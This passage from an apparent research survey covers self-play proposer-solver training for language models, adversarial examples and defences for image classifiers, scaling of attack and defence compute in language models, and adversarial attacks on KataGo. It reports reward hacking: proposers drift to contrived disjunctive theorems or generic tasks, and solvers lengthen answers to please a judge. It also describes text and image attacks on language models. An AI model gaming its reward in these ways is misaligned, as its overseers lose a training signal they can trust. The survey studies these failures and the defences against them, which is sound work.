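In DiCode, a language model writes levels for a separate agent, and in ACEvo and the Core War experiments, a fixed language model writes both sides' programs. In a *proposer-solver loop*, the language model itself improves. The *proposer* role writes problems and the *solver* role attempts them. The proposer earns a reward for problems that the solver gets right some of the time, and the solver earns one for each right answer. Both roles learn by reinforcement learning, so the proposer has to keep finding new problems as the solver improves. People don't have to collect problems by hand, but the loop still needs a way to check the answers.

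### Marking by code and by vote

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses one model as both proposer and solver, and checks its answers by running code. Each problem starts from a short Python program, an input and an output. The solver has to predict the output, find an input that gives a stated output, or write a program that fits some examples. The system gets the output by running the program, not from the proposer, so the recorded answer is right by construction. It rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs on two runs.

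Let r be the solver's average success rate over several attempts. The proposer earns

1 − r if r is strictly between 0 and 1, and 0 otherwise.

Unlike learnability, this formula gives the highest reward for problems the solver rarely solves. But the solver may fail a very hard problem on every attempt, and the proposer then gets no reward. If the solver makes n attempts at a problem with a true success rate of p, the average reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)^n. With eight attempts, this peaks at 0.65 when p is about 26%, and it is only 0.07 when p is 1%. Like learnability, this reward gives no worst-case guarantee.

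Training raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model on code and maths benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. Its maths score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on code. Larger models gained more, but Llama 3.1 8B gained 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from training on human-written maths problems.

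Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, replaced the code with a vote. The proposer and solver are separate copies of one model. The solver answers each maths question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. If a share q of the answers match the label, the proposer earns

1 − 2|q − 1/2|,

minus a penalty for questions worded like others in the same batch. This is 1 when five of ten answers agree and 0 when all ten do. The updated proposer then writes 8,000 questions, and the solver trains on those where three to seven answers agreed. It earns 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise.

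The table gives average maths scores for three sizes of Qwen3 model.

| Parameters | Untrained | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 | Iteration 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4 billion | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

Most of the gain came in the first iteration. The larger models peaked later, but all three ended below their best score.

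### When a shared error wins the vote

Suppose the right answer to a counting question is 12, but the solver usually forgets a case and gets 10. In ten attempts, it answers 10 six times, 12 three times and 15 once. The label is therefore 10, the most common answer. The proposer earns a reward of 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8, and the question passes the filter. In training, the solver earns a reward of 1 for answering 10 and 0 for answering 12.

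If each update multiplies the probability of the rewarded answer by 1.5 and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, then after two updates the solver answers 10 about 77% of the time and 12 about 17% of the time. If the proposer asks a similar question again, roughly eight of ten answers will agree, and the filter will discard the question as too easy. The solver has learned the error and no longer trains on the questions that could reveal it. A sound checker would have scored the solver at 30% on the same question and pushed it toward 12.

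Voting gives the right label whenever the right answer is the most common one, even if most attempts are wrong. This may be why the early iterations help. The filter also removes some bad labels, because answers to an ambiguous question tend to vary. Without the filter, R-Zero's average on general reasoning benchmarks fell from 31.2 to 26.7.

Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Practice*, also discard questions whose top two answers have similar vote counts, since ten new attempts might produce a different label. But an error shared across attempts often has a clear lead, so this filter can miss it. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) rewards the proposer when several solvers disagree, which helps only if the solvers make different mistakes.

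### Theorems that drifted into disjunctions

The proposer can go wrong even when the checker is perfect. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used Lean, a proof checker that accepts only valid proofs. The solver, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2, attempted each theorem in a fixed list of 3,323 eight times per round, for about 200 rounds. For every theorem still unproved, a proposer that started as a copy of the solver wrote a simpler, related theorem for practice. The proposer's reward was 0 if the solver never proved the practice theorem, or if that theorem was among the easiest 30% of its batch. Otherwise, the reward was 1 minus the solver's success rate.

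With this reward alone, the proposer drifted toward long, contrived theorems. Over 80% had a *disjunction* ("A or B or C") as their conclusion, compared with under 10% on the original list. The conclusions also became nearly ten times as long. Proving any one part of a disjunction proves the whole, so much of the difficulty presumably lay in finding which part to prove. The proposer now supplied far more theorems that the solver could sometimes prove, but these did little to help the solver with the original list.

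The remedy adds a third role, the *Guide*, played by another copy of the model. The Guide gives a practice theorem up to 5 points for relevance to its target, up to 2 for a simple conclusion and 1 for having no redundant premises. An overly complex conclusion brings the total to 0. The proposer's reward is the Guide's score times the difficulty reward. For example, if a lemma scores 7 and the solver proves it in two of eight attempts, the reward is 7 × 0.75 = 5.25 before rescaling. A theorem with a convoluted conclusion made of unrelated alternatives gets no reward, however hard it is. With the Guide, the practice theorems stayed about as long as those on the original list and contained about as few disjunctions.

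Bailey and colleagues estimated where training would level off by fitting a curve to the share of the list proved so far. The fitted ceiling was 7% higher than for ordinary reinforcement learning on the same list. The Guide accounted for less than half of that gain. The ceiling was 67.1% with it and 65.5% without it, and the fit is uncertain by about 1.1 points. Showing the proposer an unproved theorem mattered more. A proposer given neither a target theorem nor the Guide did no better than ordinary training. A proposer that was given targets but never updated did better, but the solver soon mastered its problems.

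After 6.3 million attempts, the small model had proved more theorems on the list than the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did with four attempts per theorem. By then the small model had tried each unproved theorem around 1,500 times and trained on its successful attempts. The comparison shows how much long practice on a fixed list can achieve, but not that the small model is the better prover.

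Collapse can also start with the solver. Under another common training rule, the solver's attempts at each problem became nearly identical, so it proved most theorems either every time or never. The proposer then received almost no reward and stopped learning, which is a form of disengagement.

The Guide's scoring rules also depended on human judgment. The researchers wrote them after a long trial run in which they read the generated theorems and noted the flaws. A longer run might produce theorems with flaws that the rules don't cover, and the researchers expect a Guide that never learns to be inadequate for the hardest problems.

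### Loss of variety

In R-Zero, the proposer's questions become repetitive. In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) ran a slightly modified version for five iterations and found that the questions narrowed to a small set of templates between the first and second iterations. Measures of repeated wording barely changed, so a developer who tracked only those would have missed the narrowing. By the last iteration, only 6.4% of the 8-billion-parameter proposer's questions fell in the range where three to seven of ten answers agreed.

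Their remedy blocks a random 15% or 25% of the model's vocabulary while the proposer writes each batch, so the proposer can't always reuse the same wording. At 8 billion parameters, blocking 25% raised the solver's average maths score from 39.4 to 43.8. At 4 billion, blocking 25% lowered the score from 38.3 to 36.5, while blocking 15% raised it to 39.3. The blocked percentage therefore needs tuning for each model.

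R-Zero's own repetition penalty doesn't prevent the collapse because it compares wording within one batch, so it misses both paraphrases and repeats from earlier batches (Mishra, 2026, *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*). Mishra's method, Prism, sorts questions by meaning into 128 groups and keeps a running count of the questions in each. It multiplies the reward for a question of suitable difficulty by 1 + 5e^(−n/m), where n is the count for that question's group and m is the average count across groups. The multiplier is 6 for an empty group, 2.8 for a group with the average count and 1.2 for a group with three times the average.

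Prism beat R-Zero by 4.0 points on problems from the AMC, a US school competition, and by 3.7 on Minerva Math. But it also favours easier questions and starts each new proposer from the latest solver, so variety may not explain the whole gain. Its groups come from about 12,500 human-written problems, so it still depends on human data.

### Data with nothing left to learn

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that self-play stalls when its new data doesn't contain more *learnable information*, meaning structure that a learner of limited size and computing time can pick up. Random digits contain none, because training doesn't make them easier to predict. Text that the learner already predicts perfectly also contains none.

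To estimate the quantity, they train a model on the data and compare its prediction errors before and after:

learnable information ≈ Σ (error on each token when the model first meets it − the trained model's error on it).

If the error on a token falls from 3 bits to 1, the token adds 2 bits.

Absolute Zero argues that a limited learner can gain from working on a problem in its harder direction, even if a closed loop can't add information to what is already in the model's weights. Running a program forward is easy, but finding an input that produces a given output may be hard. The method creates problems in the easy direction and trains the solver in the hard one.

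In small experiments with Absolute Zero's tasks, the estimated information fluctuated sharply between iterations instead of rising. The solver got worse, and the proposer's problems became repetitive. This fits the diagnosis but doesn't show that a lack of information caused the decline. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the measure is new and that learnable structure may be useless for the intended task. The disjunctions may be an example, since the solver could learn to prove them without getting much better at the target theorems.

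### What makes a problem hard

R-Zero's proposer earns the full reward when the solver splits its answers five to five, whatever the cause. The solver may not have mastered a method that the question needs, but the wording may also be convoluted, or the question may have two reasonable readings. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), a paper on training models to use tools on images, argues that this reward measures only the solver's confusion, not whether practice on the problem would improve its tool use.

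To check how many of the generated questions were sound, Dineen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini judge and solve the 510 questions of suitable difficulty from the last iteration of the 8-billion-parameter model without blocked vocabulary. It judged 465 well posed but agreed with the recorded answer on only 163. At least 302 questions (59%) were therefore well posed but probably had a wrong recorded answer. GPT-4.1 mini makes mistakes too, so the true figure may be lower, but wrong answers seem to be a much bigger problem here than ambiguity. Blocking vocabulary doubled the number of questions with confirmed answers to 325 but lowered their share from 32% to 23%.

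Wei and colleagues look for the weakness that causes a solver to fail. They observe that a proposer can lengthen a question with story text without adding a mathematical constraint. Many different questions can also expose the same mistake, so difficulty scores don't show what the solver should practise.

DiagEvo uses a separate language model to compare a failed attempt with one that matches the label, identify where the reasoning first diverges, and record the cause, such as failing to check when an inequality becomes an equality. The proposer then writes new questions around the most frequent causes. On nine benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 57.4% with DiagEvo, 53.8% with R-Zero, and 50.0% before training with either. DiagEvo still takes its labels from a vote, so if a label is wrong, the step recorded as an error may be correct.

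### When another model is the judge

Research reports, plans and stories have no single answer that a program can check, so *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge. The proposer writes a task based on a Wikipedia document, and the judge writes marking criteria from the same document. The solver sees only the task and has to search for the facts, so the criteria contain information it doesn't start with.

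Using a judge led to two further failures. Without a check that tasks were related to their documents, the proposer drifted to generic tasks that still earned the reward. Without a length penalty, the solver wrote longer and longer answers, because the judge tended to score them higher. With both safeguards, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's average score on eight open-ended benchmarks rose from 24.4 to 34.8 in three iterations. Training on about 9,000 curated prompts instead gave 33.4.

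A language model also scored those benchmarks, and it may favour some of the same kinds of answers as the judge. Short factual questions give stronger evidence because they have definite answers. The solver's average score on them rose from 45.9 to 59.7, although it had practised only on open-ended tasks.

A frozen judge also limits how far the solver can improve, because it eventually can't distinguish a good answer from a better one. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) therefore train the judge too, on pairs of answers whose ranking they assume in advance. They assume that the solver's answer is better than the proposer's, because only the solver is trained to answer, and that an answer assembled from solved subtasks is better than one written in a single attempt. With this judge, scores kept rising for at least ten iterations, while those of the comparison methods declined after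 two. Either assumption can be wrong for a particular pair, though, and the loop has no independent check. The judge also started as an existing reward model, so it brought in knowledge from outside the loop.

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and concluded that self-improvement is strongest where the checker is strongest. Formal proof checkers rank highest and models' assessments of their own work lowest. Some comparisons don't follow this order. In tests by Huang and colleagues, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 49.9 in maths after R-Zero, which marks answers by vote, and 46.4 after Absolute Zero, which marks them more reliably by running code. The model practised maths under R-Zero and code under Absolute Zero, so the choice of problems probably mattered more here than the quality of the marking.

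### What laboratories have published

Researchers at technology companies have published several of these loops, including R-Zero at Tencent and DiagEvo at Meituan. Google DeepMind has disclosed a related method in AlphaProof, its system for proving olympiad-level theorems. According to Bailey and colleagues, AlphaProof uses a fixed Gemini model to write practice problems while it works on a target theorem. In their own experiments, a fixed proposer eventually stopped producing useful problems, but they used a much smaller model and a much longer list of targets than AlphaProof does.

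The solvers in the experiments described here had between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models. Absolute Zero's gains grew with model size and R-Zero's decline came later in larger models, so results could be better at the largest scales. Chen, Wang and Qu note that outsiders know only what leading laboratories choose to publish about their use of self-improvement.

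## Robustness measured against an attacker's search budget

The proposers in the last section get no reward for problems that the solver always fails, and those are the problems an attacker would look for. Researchers have studied such attackers most thoroughly in image classification. A change too small for a person to notice can make a network mistake a school bus for an ostrich. An image altered in this way is an *adversarial example*, and *adversarial training* means training a network on the adversarial examples found against its current version. This is an adversarial curriculum whose generator may only make small changes to existing images. The altered images need no new labels, because such a small change shouldn't alter what the image shows.

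### A maximisation inside a minimisation

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the aim as

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)].

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, x for an image, y for its correct label and L for the loss. The attacker adds a change δ from a permitted set S. Usually each colour value can change by at most ε, commonly 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, or about 3%.

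The maximum is inside the average, so the attacker chooses a separate change for each image, and the formula then averages the results over all images. It therefore describes the worst case near typical images, and a network can do well on it while failing completely on 1 image in 10,000.

Exact maximisation is generally infeasible for a large network, so training substitutes an attack that finds a bad change, though perhaps not the worst one. The simplest is the one-step attack of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It calculates whether raising each colour value would raise or lower the loss, then moves every value by the full ε in the harmful direction:

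x + ε × sign(gradient of L with respect to x).

A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values. Suppose each affects the loss equally strongly and the loss is close to linear for changes this small. The one-step attack moves every value in the direction that increases the loss, so all 3,072 contributions add up. If the attacker picks the directions at random, most contributions cancel, typically leaving the equivalent of about √3,072, or 55. With one gradient calculation, the attacker can therefore do about 55 times as much damage as a typical random change of the same size. The chance that a random change does even half as much damage as the gradient attack is below 1 in 10^166.

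Training on one-step examples reduced the error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. But real loss functions are curved, so a single long step can miss much worse changes nearby. Mądry and colleagues used a many-step attack called *projected gradient descent*. It takes a small step, pulls back any value that has moved by more than ε, recalculates the gradient and repeats. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, their best network classified 46% of images correctly under this attack.

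They also tested how close the attack comes to the maximum loss. For several images, they restarted it from 100,000 random points within the permitted set. The runs ended at many different altered images, but the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that a network that resists this attack would resist any attack that relies only on gradients. They compared this limit on the attacker to the limits on computing time that cryptographers assume.

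### Defences that only stopped the search

A defence can make the inner search fail without removing the adversarial examples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or numerically useless. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially.

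For example, some defences cleaned each image before passing it to the network, using a step that has no usable gradient, and this stalled the gradient attack. But the cleaned image closely resembles the original, so the researchers ran the cleaning step normally and, when calculating gradients, treated it as if it left the image unchanged. These gradients were slightly wrong but good enough to find adversarial examples. Accuracy dropped to zero for four of the seven defences. The network that Mądry and colleagues had trained kept an accuracy of 47%.

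Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of a broken search:

- One-step attacks work better than many-step attacks.
- Attacks without access to the network work better than attacks with access.
- Attacks that may change the image without limit still sometimes fail.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient search finds none.
- A larger permitted change doesn't make attacks more successful.

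The 2014 network shows a mild case of the second sign. Adversarial examples made for a different network that had no adversarial training fooled it 19.6% of the time, compared with 17.9% for examples made against the 2014 network itself.

Passing all five checks doesn't prove that a defence is robust. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it misses some defences that merely hide their gradients.

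Searches that use little compute can still be useful in training. Wong and Rice (2020) found in *Fast is better than free* that one-step training works as well as many-step training if each attack starts from a random point. In six minutes, they trained a CIFAR-10 network to 45% accuracy under many-step attack. They also described a failure called *catastrophic overfitting*, in which a network abruptly loses its resistance to many-step attacks while still resisting the one-step attack it trains on. The training score doesn't reveal this, so the developer has to test with a stronger search than the one used in training.

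Learning theory also supports searching as widely in training as the attacker will later. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, studies learners that can ask for a counterexample within a given distance of a training example. If that distance is smaller than the change an attacker may make, no learner can guarantee robustness on every data distribution for many kinds of classification rule. If the two distances are equal, robust learning becomes possible. Gourdeau also proves that without such counterexamples, the amount of data needed to learn even some very simple rules on bit strings robustly grows exponentially with the number of bits the attacker may change.

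### What 10,000 failed attempts prove

Suppose each attempt by an attacker independently finds a failure with probability p. At least one of k attempts then succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

The table gives this probability for 10,000 attempts.

| Chance per attempt | Chance of finding at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.995% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% |
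| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.0% |

A tester who finds no failures in 10,000 attempts can be 95% confident that p, the probability that an attempt finds a failure, is below about 3 in 10,000, but can't conclude that p is zero.

The value of p depends on the search as well as the network. If an attack in the linear example above needed to do at least half as much damage as the gradient attack to succeed, random changes would have a p below 10^−166, while the gradient attack would succeed on its first attempt. Passing a test with random changes therefore doesn't show that a network can resist a gradient attack. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but an attacker who learns from failed attempts may need far fewer.

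By the same arithmetic, if 1 starting point in a million led to a much more harmful change, the experiment's 100,000 restarts had about a 90% chance of missing it. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that such isolated maxima may exist and claim only that gradient methods have trouble finding them.

### Current scores on image benchmarks

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares RobustBench's results with those of networks trained for ordinary accuracy. The table gives the most robust network on each of three benchmarks as of July 2026. CIFAR-100 has small images in 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

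| Benchmark | Permitted change | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on unaltered images | Best ordinary network, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The best CIFAR-10 result has risen by about 29 percentage points since 2017, and the tests now use a more varied set of attacks. But the newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, and attacks still succeed on a quarter of CIFAR-10 images. True robustness may be lower, because AutoAttack isn't tailored to each network's defence.

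Perfect accuracy may not be attainable when images are altered this much. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) cites work on CIFAR-10 in which accuracy under attack levelled off near 90%, partly because some altered images also fool people.

The scores are also weak evidence of robustness to changes outside the permitted set. Zimmerli and colleagues trained networks on photographs overlaid with coloured geometric patterns. The networks handled patterns with new shapes but not new colours.

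### Robustness as a curve

A robustness score describes a defence at one level of attack. A fuller description is the curve s(c), the highest success rate that any attacker can achieve with a computation budget of c. The curve never falls as c grows, because an attacker need not use the whole budget. With unlimited c, s(c) measures the same worst case as exploitability. As with exploitability, known attacks give only a lower bound on s(c).

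Two curves can cross. The figures below are invented attack success rates for two defences.

| Attack compute | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 100 | 20% | 15% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 20% |

Defence A would look better in a test at the smallest budget, although defence B is much safer against an attacker with a large budget. Defence A may only slow the search, as the obfuscated gradients did.

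The defender also has a compute budget, which it can use during training or when answering queries. Training-time compute is used once and covers every later answer, but the defender has to use it before seeing the attack. Answer-time compute is used on every query, including harmless ones, but the defender can direct it at the specific input it has received.

### Adversarial examples that nobody can afford to find

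A classifier can be safe in practice even though adversarial examples exist for almost all its inputs. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) constructs such a classifier using digital signatures. A signature is a short string that anyone can check with a public key but only the holder of a matching secret key can produce efficiently.

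The construction starts with an ordinary classifier that is vulnerable to small changes to its input, and attaches to each input a signature of that input. The new classifier first checks the signature. If it is invalid, the classifier reports tampering and gives no label, which counts as a failed attack. An attacker who alters the input therefore needs a new valid signature. Each input also carries its own public key, which is encoded so redundantly that an attacker who replaced it would exceed the permitted change.

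An attacker with unlimited time can try every possible signature. If signatures have 128 bits and only one is valid for the altered input, each random guess succeeds with probability 2^−128, or about 1 in 3 × 10^38. So s(c) stays near the classifier's ordinary error rate for any realistic c and rises only at budgets far beyond that.

This argument assumes that secure signatures exist, which nobody has proved. Garg and colleagues show that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. If a classifier is safer against efficient attackers than against unlimited ones, and an efficient program can generate the data, then an efficient program can also generate SAT formulas that are almost always satisfiable but that no efficient algorithm can solve. Such a generator would imply that P differs from NP.

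The task is artificial, since photographs don't have signatures that certify their pixels. Garg and colleagues leave open whether similar protection is possible for natural problems such as image classification.

### When one side has the square of the other's budget

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, revised in October 2026, consider attackers who may submit any input, not just a slightly altered one. The defender answers each input and may also flag it as suspicious. They define two ways of winning:

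- A *transferable attack* is a single procedure that makes every defender below a given size answer many inputs wrongly, while those defenders flag its inputs about as often as natural ones.
- An *adversarial defence* publishes one accurate model and a flagging rule. Every attacker below a given size either fails to fool the model often or changes how often the rule flags inputs.

A theorem for classification establishes that, for a budget of S logic gates, there is either an attack within that budget that beats every defender with well below √S gates, or a defence within it that holds against every attacker with well below √S gates. If S is 10^12, the losing side has fewer than about a million gates, ignoring constant factors. The theorem doesn't establish what happens when both sides have equal budgets.

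The proof applies the minimax theorem to a game between all small attackers and all small defenders. A near-optimal mixed strategy picks at random from a set of circuits, and the size of the set it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of opponents, much like the number of training rounds in the multiplicative-weights bound. There are roughly 2^(s log s) circuits with s gates, so the strategy needs about s log s circuits. Each has s gates, so the total is about s² gates, up to logarithmic factors.

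This result needs no cryptographic assumptions, but it requires that circuits of nearly √S gates can learn the task and that each input has only one correct label. The guarantees are also modest. With one choice of constants, the attack causes errors on 21% of inputs, and the flag rates differ by at most 2 percentage points. The corresponding defence either limits errors to 54% or has a flag rate that differs from normal by at least 0.1 percentage points.

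The proof fails for generative tasks, where a question can have many valid answers. Its defence flags an input when two models disagree, but both might be right. Gluch and colleagues construct such a task with neither a transferable attack nor an adversarial defence when the gap is slightly less than quadratic, although a defender who computes after seeing the input can still win.

In this task, every question has a hidden level, and a valid answer to a question at level ℓ is itself a question at level ℓ + √ℓ or higher. Reaching a high level requires a long computation that parallel processing can't shorten. An attacker can feed a fixed model's answers back to it as new questions. If each answer advances the level by √ℓ, about 2,000 rounds are enough to reach level 1,000,000. Eventually the level exceeds what the model's training could have prepared it for, and the model gives an invalid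 answer. Encryption hides the level, so the model can't recognise the dangerous question. A defender who is allowed more computation after receiving that question can carry out the next √ℓ steps on the encrypted data.

With a training budget of S, this defender needs only about √S steps per answer to resist attackers with a budget proportional to S. Any fixed model that is trained within a similar budget and is small enough to run in far fewer than √S steps is unsafe even against much weaker attackers. This part of the theory needs strong cryptographic assumptions, including the existence of encryption that allows computation on hidden data, short proofs that a long computation was done correctly, and problems that parallel computing can't solve faster.

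The theorem proves that answer-time compute can add robustness that training can't, but not that it does so for today's models. The defender in the construction produces its answer with a separate computation instead of the trained model, so it isn't much like a language model that reasons for longer.

### Reasoning for longer under attack

*Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work by Zaremba and colleagues, who found that longer reasoning made language models more resistant to many text attacks but helped much less with altered images. Attacks on one reasoning model succeeded 46% of the time at first and 39% of the time with the most reasoning tested.

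McDonald and colleagues propose that answer-time compute helps more when training has already prepared the model for inputs like the attacked ones. Longer reasoning added little robustness to a 20-billion-parameter model at first, but it helped significantly after they adversarially trained the part of the model that processes images.

In another test, models were told to ignore the text in an image while an attacker altered the image to make them repeat that text. The instruction made the attack much harder on a model with extensive adversarial training, made little difference for one with moderate training, and didn't protect one with none. The test had only two runs per setting, but the results suggest that inference-time compute can't replace robust training.

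Gluch and colleagues cite two studies that give further reason for caution. One found that longer reasoning can make models less robust if attackers can read it. The other found that image defences that adapt to each input were no better than fixed defences against attacks designed for them, although all needed more computation.

### Attack and defence compute in language models

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured the trade-off between attack and defence compute. They mostly used language models adapted to classify text, for instance as spam or not, because classification makes it clear whether an attack has succeeded. The models had 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters. The attacks searched automatically for text to add to the input that would change the model's answer.

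Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably safer. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against a model with 12 billion parameters. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Attack success rose smoothly with attack compute in both defended and undefended models, and further searching helped at every budget.

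In each round of adversarial training, the researchers attacked 200 more examples and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary ones. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. In one spam test, adversarial training that used 0.001% as much compute as the model's original training reduced an attack's success rate from 50% to below 10%.

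They then calculated how much attack compute was needed to keep a 2% success rate as the defender trained for longer. For every model size, the attack compute needed grew more slowly than defence compute, with a slope below 1 on a log-log graph. If the slope were 0.5, a defender who used 100 times as much compute would force the attacker to use only 10 times as much. The slope compares growth rates, not total compute. The attacker in these tests also had to search again for each new input, while the defender trained only once.

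The balance shifted toward the defender as models grew. If this trend continues, attacking a large enough model could eventually take more resources than defending it. This extrapolates beyond the sizes tested, and it depends on the attack. Larger models kept most of their robustness when the researchers moved the added text slightly from its position in training, but no model reliably resisted the attack when they moved the text much further.

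In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (October 2026), Canale reanalysed part of these data with a preregistered method to estimate how much adversarial training a model needs before a fixed attack succeeds at most 10% of the time. On the spam task, this amount grew in proportion to N^0.60, where N is the model's number of parameters. A model ten times as large therefore needed about four times as much compute for defence. Its original training used ten times as much compute, so the share used for defence fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest, which had 2.6 billion parameters.

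| Task | Exponent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Spam detection | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 |
| Judging film reviews | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 |
| Checking whether two passwords match | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 |
| Comparing the lengths of two words | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 |

This is compatible with the attacker's advantage that Howe and colleagues found. They kept the model fixed and let both budgets grow, whereas Canale fixed the attack's number of search steps and let the model grow. The exponent measures what it takes to stay at one point on the curve s(c), and an attacker who takes more steps moves to another point.

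The exponent may also be too low. Smaller models had trained for more rounds, against attacks that became stronger more gradually, which probably increased the search budget needed to attack them successfully. Among the four smallest models, which all trained for the same number of rounds, the estimated exponent was 0.25, but with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87.

The result also depends on how extensively the training attack searches. Howe and colleagues trained some models against random additions to the text. In Canale's analysis, the stronger attack's success rate against these models never fell below 15% at any model size or amount of training measured, so none met the 10% target.

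## Go programs under repeated attack and defence

Go should be one of the easier settings for building a robust program. The best programs play far above human level, so a general lack of skill can't explain their failures. An attacker can only place a stone or pass, which gives it fewer options than altering an image or a sentence would. The game is also zero-sum, so withstanding an opponent's best moves is part of playing well, and a program needn't give up ordinary strength to become robust. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) chose Go for these reasons and tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

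All the attacks below target KataGo or programs built on it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program when this research began, learns by self-play and chooses moves by tree search, much as AlphaZero does. Researchers measure its search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but not read its weights. It trained much as KataGo had, except that it learned only from its own moves and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It began by playing randomly against early versions of KataGo, then faced stronger versions and more search.

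The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The attacker used 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's training, but the attack worked only when KataGo used very little or no search. A hand-written rule against early passing stopped the attack completely.

The researchers then repeated the training against the patched program and found a very different attack. Training it took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo. The attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, it still won 72% of 50 games.

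The attacker beats KataGo and KataGo beats human amateurs, yet amateurs beat the attacker. This is a rock-paper-scissors loop that includes a superhuman program. The spinning-top hypothesis predicts that such loops become rarer as skill rises, so KataGo's strength should have protected it.

### The encircled group

In Go, players take turns placing stones on the crossings of a grid. Stones of one colour that are next to each other along the lines form a group, and the empty points beside a group are its *liberties*. A player who fills a group's last liberty removes the whole group from the board.

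The attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones, so that KataGo's stones join into a closed ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and takes away its liberties. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the weak group inside it, as an amateur would almost every time. But KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game and plays elsewhere. It often detects the danger only one move before the attacker captures the ring.

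In a 2023 comment on *Go has been un-solved*, KataGo's developer suggested that the network tracks liberties by passing simple messages between neighbouring points. This would work in over 99.9% of cases, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn a more complicated method. But on a ring of stones, a message can travel all the way round, and the network might count the same liberties again. The developer was more than 70% confident in the general explanation, that the network misjudges rings because it is built from local operations and self-play gave it too few examples.

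One of the researchers, the Go expert Kellin Pelrine, learned the attack from game records and used it without computer help. Pelrine won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving it a nine-stone head start. The weakness is not specific to KataGo, since the trained attacker also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never trained against.

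### Practising hand-made positions

In December 2022 KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its self-play games to start from positions containing rings, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo at just 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 graphics processor), and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

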